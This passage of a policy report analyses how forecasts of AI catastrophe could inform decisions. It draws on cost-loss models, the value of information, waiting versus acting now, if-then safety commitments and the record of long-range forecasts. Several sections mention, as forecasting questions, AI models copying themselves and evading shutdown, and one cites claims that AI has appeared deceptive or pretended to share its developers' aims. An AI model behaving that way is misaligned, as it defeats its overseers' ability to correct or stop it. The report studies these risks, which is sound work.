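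An overall score can hide how much a forecast helps particular users. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score equals the forecast's total value to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Real ratios seem to cluster near the bottom of that range. He lists estimates of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards and 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft. For very heavy rain, which fell about one time in fifty, the European weather center's five-day forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, reports relative economic value for this reason and notes that the Brier score ignores the rule people will use to decide when to act.

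Forecasters can serve more users if they publish probabilities and let each user choose when to act. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US government's weather-modeling centers (NCEP), compared probabilities from a set of 14 coarser simulations with a yes-or-no forecast from a single detailed one. For forecasts three or more days ahead, every user did better with the probabilities.

For AI, the equivalent of going without protection is turning down a cheap program. The $100 program that removes 1% of the risk is worth funding if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. To reject it, someone who starts with a 20% estimate would need evidence about 250 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Someone who starts at the skeptics' 0.12% would need evidence only 1.2 times as likely. A modest improvement in forecasting could therefore change the skeptic's decision,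 but only a very large one could change the other person's.

### When the event happens at most once

The storm warnings are useful because someone has counted their hits and false alarms, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe. A government also can't default to the base rate while it waits for forecasters to prove their accuracy, because the 0.12% and the 20% are both candidates for that rate.

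Records also let forecasters correct their mistakes. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually relabel their probabilities if events happen less often than those probabilities imply. Clara's town could learn to read her 90% as 50%, but nobody can correct forecasts of AI catastrophe this way. Richardson's model also assumes a user who cares only about average expense over many cases, but extinction leaves no later cases in which to make up the loss. Expected value can still guide a single choice, but the argument for using it can't be that gains and losses will average out.

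The method for finding the limits does carry over. People can ask what probability they would give after a particular warning, what they would give if the warning never came, and whether their threshold for acting lies between the two. The answers are credences rather than frequencies, and they are only as reliable as the judgment behind them.

Even users of weather forecasts rarely know how good a forecast is. In *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009), Millner drops the usual assumption that users understand a forecast's record perfectly. The users in his model learn by reinforcement, so they become more likely to repeat a choice that has turned out well. They get less value from the same forecast than the standard calculation implies. The shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill. This is plausibly because users soon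 recognize a very good or very bad forecast, whereas a middling one is often wrong even when following it is the right policy. People who use forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to learn from, so they can overrate a forecaster as easily as underrate one.

A forecast can lead to better decisions long before its skill is proved. Some people say that improvements in hurricane forecasts have little value because it would take decades to establish that they are improvements. Jarman and Smith (2012), in *Distinguishing between skill and value in hurricane forecasting*, attribute this view to a confusion between skill and value. But until there have been enough seasons to demonstrate a forecast's skill statistically, those who use it have to trust it for some other reason, such as an understanding of how storms form.

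The value of a forecast also depends on which years it covers. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing Predictability*, model someone who continually receives new forecasts and adapts to a changing environment. If adjusting is easy, accurate predictions of the near future are worth much more than those of the distant future, and this can hold even when adjusting is difficult. For an AI safety budget that a government revises every year, a good forecast of the next two years could be worth more than one for 2100. The result is less helpful for irreversible choices.

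### Scoring questions by their answers

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions with earlier answers that would change people's minds about the long-term risk. It scores each question by its "value of information", a term it uses differently from this report so far, to mean the expected change in a person's belief, whether or not that person has a decision to make.

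The score treats uncertainty as a quantity that is greatest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

A question's score is *h* for the person's current probability, minus the average *h* they expect to have once they know the answer. Dividing the score by the current *h* gives a percentage of the maximum, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They would raise their estimate of the risk to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty.

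McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to test a way of finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, and asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if that event happened.

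The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. The best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best website question, on whether very advanced AI would be successfully aligned, scored 0.28%.

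The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to find clues about extinction. The eight forecasters also had to answer hard conditional questions quickly, and all of them were relatively skeptical about AI risk. A more worried group might have ranked the questions differently. The experts gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions.

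The institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration applied the same measure to people who disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how skeptical and concerned participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The organizers were looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. From about 250 ideas, they picked 33 questions for participants to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

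Neither group's median moved much. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. The two sides had listened to each other, and in a final survey each could summarize the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used.

The best crux was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar one would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, one who put the risk at 0.2% and one who put it at 22.9%, the researchers expected the answer to close only about one point of the gap. The worried forecaster would fall to 19.4% without such a finding and rise to 30.5% with one, while the skeptic would hardly move either way. The gap would therefore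 narrow mainly if there were no such finding, and would widen if there were.

Other often-debated questions were useless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate at all after learning whether the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or whether the government had begun to require tests of AI systems before release. Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would update most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would update most if alignment researchers became less worried. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that one reason lists of questions don't do more to settle disagreements is that people who disagree often see the world differently and think in different terms.

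People may also be poor at predicting how they would react. The median concerned participant, given about ten minutes, expected their estimate to rise to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030. When a version of the question allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Some people who had not expected new policies to affect their views changed those views substantially when policymakers began to pay attention.

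A question can score well on the institute's measure and still have no effect on a decision. If METR or a similar group reports the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, and would otherwise leave it unchanged. The median concerned participant would be at 25% with such a report and about 23% without it. By the institute's measure, the question is somewhat more informative for the concerned group (1.35% of the maximum) than for the skeptics (0.90%).

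A program that cost $100 per American and removed 0.2% of the risk would have a threshold of 0.5%. The concerned participant would pay for it regardless of what METR found, so the answer is worth nothing to them. The skeptic would pay only after a positive finding, which would raise their risk estimate to 1%. At that risk, the program's benefit is $200 a person, a net gain of $100. The median skeptic gave a positive finding a 1% chance, so the answer is worth $1 a person, or about $330 million for the country. This assumes the answer comes early enough for the program to work just as well.

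Someone's current probability limits how likely a better forecast is to change their decision. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of their estimate rising above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal the present one. If a program's threshold is ten times someone's current probability, they should therefore expect at least a 90% chance that further research will leave them unwilling to pay for it.

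### Whether forecasting research has changed decisions

Marcus Abramovitch, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that this research hasn't led to the better decisions its donors hoped for. He estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He credits the movement's other spending with getting hens out of cages and saving lives from malaria, but he knows of no case in which forecasting led to demonstrably better decisions. He thinks people keep funding it because it is enjoyable and part of the movement's culture. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that even organizations that champion forecasting struggle to use it in their own decisions.

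Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, disagrees in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He writes that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models improve, and has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. His clearest public example is a decision by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better AI tests. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament had suggested that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests did little to explain disagreements about AI's impact. The funder told the institute that these findings contributed to its decision.

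In that case a forecast helped to change a decision, which is more than Abramovitch found. The evidence is still weak, because the same funder paid for the conditional-trees study and the adversarial collaboration, and nobody has shown that the money did more good than it would have done elsewhere. A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One commenter replied to Rosenberg that superforecasters put the risk of extinction far too low, and that the institute's advice may therefore have weakened the companies' policies. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. Their agreement makes the advice less controversial but doesn't show that it was right.

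Rosenberg concedes that forecasting research has had far less impact than he hoped, and that both experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. An organizer of yearly AI forecasting surveys, replying on LessWrong to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, said the surveys were meant to show how fast AI was moving compared with expectations and who predicted it best, not to guide important decisions directly. Such surveys could still be valuable later if they help governments decide whom to believe.

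The best argument for spending on forecasting research is that the decisions it could inform are so large. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. Financial savings alone could also justify the research. If $100 million of it had a 0.3% chance of sparing the United States a useless $33 billion program, it would roughly pay for itself. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small chance by a big number, because he thinks people are very bad at estimating small percentages. The 0.3% is a guess, and is itself a forecast of what forecasting research would achieve. Experiments that gave forecasts to some decision-makers and not to others could replace the guess. A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts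 of research results, wrote in the same discussion that she knew of no such randomized trial but was working on one.

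## Acting now or waiting for clearer evidence

Better forecasts take time, and AI development continues in the meantime. A government that doubts today's forecasts can pay for protection now and risk wasting the money, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. The simple cost-loss rule can't be used to choose between these options because it only compares protecting now with never protecting.

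### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be better than anything a decision-maker could commit to today. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of a forest whose owner could clear it for farming. To simplify the numbers, suppose clearing the forest now yields crops worth 200. Keeping it is worth 320 if its species turn out to be valuable and 60 if they don't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, keeping the forest is worth 190 on average, so clearing it looks slightly better.

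But suppose the owner can wait a few years and find out whether the species are valuable. If they are, the owner keeps the forest and gets 320. If they aren't, the owner clears it late and gets 140, having lost some harvests. Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, 30 more than the better of the two immediate choices. That 30 is the option value of waiting. It exists because a cleared forest doesn't grow back and because the owner learns something in time to use it. An owner who expected to learn nothing would do better to clear the forest at once.

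In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

### When harm and precaution are both hard to undo

People on opposite sides of the debate about AI rules can appeal to option value, which favors whichever choice is easier to undo. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) advises legislators to see where problems arise before passing an AI bill, because they can still pass it later. He notes that American agencies can already use consumer-protection and product-recall powers against harmful AI. Passing a law is harder to undo than waiting, since governments rarely repeal regulations, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points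 out. But an AI developer that holds back a model can also release it later, whereas it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how the two kinds of irreversibility favor opposite choices. In his example, a policy that costs $2 billion would end pollution that would otherwise do $2.5 billion of damage on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors adopting it now. But the damage per ton could rise or fall by half, and in ten years the government will know which. This makes waiting better by $87 million. If the pollution breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage done while the government waits lasts longer, and adopting the policy now is better by $162 million.

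Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. If the damage per ton could either fall to zero or double, the average stays the same, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The government would adopt the policy in year ten anyway if the damage turned out to be high, so the comparison depends on the low case, in which waiting avoids spending the government would have regretted. This reasoning assumes that a late policy still prevents all the damage from then on. That assumption fails if an AI catastrophe kills everyone in year eight, before the policy is adopted.

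Expected scientific progress can also be a reason for more caution now, but only under fairly restrictive conditions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find that it justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence (roughly, how much more they save when the future becomes less certain) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

A pause in AI development has option value only if people learn something during it. If regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, a pause delays those discoveries. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that this generally favors faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is weaker if adoption is irreversible, because regulators may learn of a harm they can no longer fix. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* suggests looking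 for ways to learn about harms in the laboratory instead of through use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, society is never worse off when a developer goes slower than the limit because of private bad news. The limit gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator who doesn't know what the developer knows or how much it stands to gain. But the regulator still needs an initial forecast of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

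### Waiting for the next forecast

Meteorologists have a version of the cost-loss model for this choice. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) gives the example of someone who has planned an event for Saturday and can cancel it on Thursday, or wait for a better forecast on Friday and pay more to cancel then.

Suppose canceling costs $2,000 on Thursday and $4,000 on Friday, and bad weather on the day costs $10,000. On Thursday the forecast gives a 30% chance of bad weather. That is above the simple threshold of 20%, so the basic rule favors canceling. But suppose there is a 25% chance that Friday's forecast will say 90% and a 75% chance that it will say 10%. An organizer who waits would cancel in the first case and go ahead in the second, at an expected cost of

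0.25 × $4,000 + 0.75 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $1,750

which is less than $2,000, so it is better to wait. Now suppose Friday's forecast will be less decisive, with a 40% chance of saying 60% and a 60% chance of saying 10%. Thursday's forecast is still 30%, but waiting now costs $2,200 on average, and the organizer should cancel at once.

In general, let C₂ be the cost of canceling on Thursday and C₁ the cost on Friday. Let *p*′ be the chance that Friday's forecast will lead the organizer to cancel, and *p̂* the chance of bad weather if it doesn't. The organizer should cancel on Thursday if

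C₂ < *p*′C₁ + (1 − *p*′)*p̂*L

Jewson and colleagues tried the method on real temperature forecasts. It led to better decisions overall than three simpler methods, although the best of the three beat it in some settings. Meteorologists can estimate *p*′ and *p̂* from past forecast errors, but people who forecast AI catastrophe have to guess how much clearer the evidence will become.

The method can still show which guesses matter. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, in any units, and has a 5% chance of happening. A program costs 2 and removes half the risk if it starts now. Acting now is worth

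0.05 × 0.5 × 100 − 2 = 0.5

Alternatively, the government can wait and pay for the program only after a warning. Suppose warnings come before 60% of catastrophes, and that there is a 10% chance of a false alarm if no catastrophe is coming. The chance of a true warning is then 3% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so the government has a 12.5% chance of paying. If the program removes a fraction *e* of the risk that remains when it starts late, waiting is worth

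0.03 × *e* × 100 − 0.125 × 2 = 3*e* − 0.25

This is more than 0.5 only if *e* is above 0.25. So waiting is better if late action still removes more than a quarter of the risk, even though early action would remove half. Waiting usually saves the government the cost of the program, which makes up for some of the lost effectiveness. The next table shows how the answer changes with the quality of the warnings.

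| Catastrophes with a warning | False alarms | Value of waiting | Late action must remove more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5*e* − 0.10 | 12% |
| 60% | 10% | 3*e* − 0.25 | 25% |
| 60% | 30% | 3*e* − 0.63 | 38% |
| 30% | 10% | 1.5*e* − 0.22 | 48% |

In the last row, waiting only makes sense if late action is almost as effective as early action.

Whether to act now or wait also depends on the level of risk. At a 20% risk, acting now is worth 8, while waiting for a warning with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate is worth 5.6 even if the delay doesn't make the program less effective. At a 1% risk, acting now loses 1.5, but waiting for the same warning is worth about 0.1 if late action still removes half the risk. Someone too skeptical to start the program today could still want a plan for using it later.

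### Agreeing in advance what to do

AI developers have made plans of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises to take certain precautions once an AI model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if the precautions aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't get this help from it and terrorists couldn't steal it. By 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar policies.

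People who disagree about timing can agree to such a plan without accepting each other's forecasts for 2100. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon also expect the precautions to start soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing.

The plan requires someone to detect the ability in time, which is hard. The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the AI model and see whether they could make and release a weapon, but nobody can run that test safely. Most developers use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give terrorists useful advice, but a good score doesn't show that it would. A model that does badly may also do much better with different instructions or extra tools. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests starting the precautions when a model seems to be getting close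 to the ability.

An if-then commitment needs a buffer between its trigger and the danger that is long enough for both testing and precautions. If a conclusive test takes six months and the safeguards then take a year to build, the developer needs a trigger that models will reach at least 18 months before they become dangerous. If progress is twice as fast as expected, that trigger gives only nine months. The commitment therefore also depends on a forecast, but one that covers a year or two and can soon be checked.

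Governments may need longer. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that a state has to know, well before a threshold is crossed, who will act and with what legal powers, money and expertise. They rated whether governments could use 13 kinds of emergency response across a range of imagined AI crises, and judged that in the vast majority of cases a government couldn't do so in time without preparing first. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and no more than two people rated each response. But a government that has to pass a law before it can order a dangerous model shut down would lose much of the time a warning gave it.

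### What happened when AI reached the thresholds

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tying automatic responses to AI milestones. AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that its makers expected to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because people can't easily specify the right threshold in advance and then disagree about what it means when AI crosses it. They prefer that planners review their plans when AI reaches a milestone. For example, they say planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own.

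The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that AI has now done, or nearly done, both. But its triggers were chosen after the fact, and governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed an examination, so neither case shows what happens when someone has agreed to a response beforehand.

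In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy had worked in some ways, leading the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons and, in May 2025, to adopt stricter safeguards at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

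But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company also found that governments were slow to act and that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

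Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets itself nonbinding public goals and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the company broke its word.

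The cost-loss rule may explain why ambiguous tests were enough to bring in filters but not to sustain the promise of a pause. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Filters that cost 1% of the possible loss and remove half the risk are worth having at any probability above 2%. A pause that costs 20% of the loss is not worth it at 10%, even if it removes all the risk, and it removes much less if rivals carry on. To justify a pause, tests would have to raise the probability much more than Anthropic's have. If a government could stop every developer at once, a pause would be more effective and therefore justified at a lower probability.

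### What to do before the evidence is clear

Waiting makes most sense for rules that are expensive, hard to repeal and aimed at poorly understood problems. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature regulation can favor large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. They also warn that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

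But they reject waiting for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events settle it. If the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time even if work starts now. Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection is only valuable if someone can still act on what they find. In the example with a 5% risk, responding to a warning isn't worthwhile if late action removes less than about 8% of the risk.

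Governments can often prepare now and leave the expensive decision for later. Sarma and colleagues suggest this for unemployment caused by AI. A government can wait to see job losses before it pays out more in benefits, but passing the laws and building the payment systems may take years. For catastrophic risk, the equivalent would be hiring people who can test AI models, deciding who has the power to stop a dangerous one, and developing safeguards before anyone needs them.

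If late action without preparation would remove only 20% of the risk in the example, waiting would be worth 0.35, less than the 0.5 from acting now. If preparation costs 0.2 and keeps late action as effective as early action, waiting is worth 1.05 after subtracting that cost. Preparing and waiting would be better than acting now as long as preparation cost less than 0.75.

Preparation can't make up for poor warnings. Mengesha and colleagues note that new AI abilities can appear abruptly, and a catastrophe could follow before anyone had tested for them. If only 20% of catastrophes came with a usable warning and false alarms stayed at 10%, waiting would be worth at most 0.29, even if late action worked as well as early action and preparation cost nothing. Someone who expects so little warning should fund the program now.

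## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Whether a government acts now or waits, it relies on probabilities for years far in the future. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts for years that had since arrived, to judge how far such probabilities can be trusted, but he learned little from them. He did the review for the funder Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts when it considers grants.

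### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but did not say whether a machine that played brilliant chess and did nothing else would count. Others are precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000, when the true figure was about 370. Even for precise forecasts, the facts can be hard to find. To check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, researchers had to guess from figures for other years.

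A list of hits and misses is also poor evidence of skill. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and someone who is right half the time is well calibrated at 50% confidence but badly overconfident at 90%. Muehlhauser could rarely compare the results with a simple baseline, so he couldn't tell good forecasts from easy ones. He also couldn't tell which methods had worked, because hardly any study was designed to show that. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their accuracy. As far as he could tell, even the organizers and funders of the best-known exercises never checked it.

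Muehlhauser found a few studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, including Fye et al. (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), but they had many of the same problems. He then commissioned the Fye team to study long-range forecasts. The resulting report, Mullins (2018), treats every forecast as a prediction that something would first happen around a given year, which makes little sense for a forecast of, say, the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random guesses that both studies used as a baseline, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins report. Success rates from such studies are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can forecast AI.

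Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock had come closest to avoiding these problems, but mostly for short-range forecasts. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, most questions looked one to six months ahead. On questions that ran longer, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year ahead, while superforecasters were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests that the best forecasters' accuracy may fall slowly, but the evidence extends only to one year, far short of 25. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

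### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock was still waiting for some longer forecasts to come due. He had asked 13 people in 1988, and 34 in 1997, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. Nearly all the candidates were countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. For each question, everyone gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

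The last of these periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better). "Specialists" are people who had studied the subject professionally, and "generalists" are the other participants.

| Subject and horizon | Share of cases that changed | Always forecasting that share | Generalists | Specialists |
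|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The baseline in the third column is demanding, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many cases would change. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was about half the baseline's, and the generalists' was about four-fifths of it. The specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did become nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Of the forecasts above 50%, 23% of the specialists' and 45% of the generalists' were false alarms.

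Specialists did no better than non-specialists on questions about borders. Both groups beat the baseline, with scores about a third lower at five and ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures only discrimination. Its score can be read as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that didn't, and guessing scores 0.5. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

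The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helped in forecasting which countries would build nuclear weapons because a country needs the technical means and a political reason to build them, and specialists know what to look for. He suggests that it didn't help with border changes because borders change for too many local reasons. For example, someone who understands Quebec may know nothing about the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

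The result is weaker than it looks from the scores. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage at spotting new ones comes from 15 specialists' opinions of three countries. According to the follow-up, a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases, with false alarms on only 4% of the others. But Pakistan was the only country to go nuclear within five years of the question, so the 82% is the share of specialists in 1997, nine of eleven, who gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

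Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, though they left out very easy cases, such as whether Iceland would get nuclear weapons. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers attribute whatever long-range skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

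They also found that people did not raise their probabilities enough for longer periods. If a country has a 20% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more gave figures for longer periods that were below what this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. The risk may not be constant, but someone who forecasts the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 and by 2100 should be able to explain how the two figures are related.

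### Scoring events that nearly happened

A forecaster can score well by luck, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some close calls had gone the other way. If Iran had built a bomb, the nuclear specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had given this a higher probability than the generalists had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built bombs too, the advantage would have shrunk to 0.36. On border changes, specialists and generalists would still have done equally well if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away.

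The result was much more fragile for nuclear war, which the 1997 group also forecast. Specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The generalists said 13% and 18%. There was no such attack, so the specialists have the better record. If one had come before 2007, the generalists would have had the lower, and therefore better, average Brier score, at 0.73 compared with 0.85 for the specialists.

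Nobody knows how close the world came to a nuclear attack. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk could have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky, with a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one. The specialists' forecast of 11% would then have been far below the correct figure of 72%, but they would still have scored better because no attack happened. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, since whoever gave the lowest probability will have the best score as long as no catastrophe happens.

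### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether people who forecast well in the short run agree about the long run. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute paid bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

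The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with AI experts putting the chance that it causes extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade each other.

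Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will prove them embarrassingly wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. This could reflect good judgment, or people with ordinary opinions may just find it easier to guess what others think.

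The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. The wording of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds, though the two formats also came with different examples. An employee of the institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could matter, because the AI experts' 3% is only about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, while the public's two answers differed by a factor of about 750,000.

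By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
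| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The experts assigned each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is some evidence that the experts understood AI better, but it is much weaker than four independent tests would provide, because the same burst of progress produced all four results.

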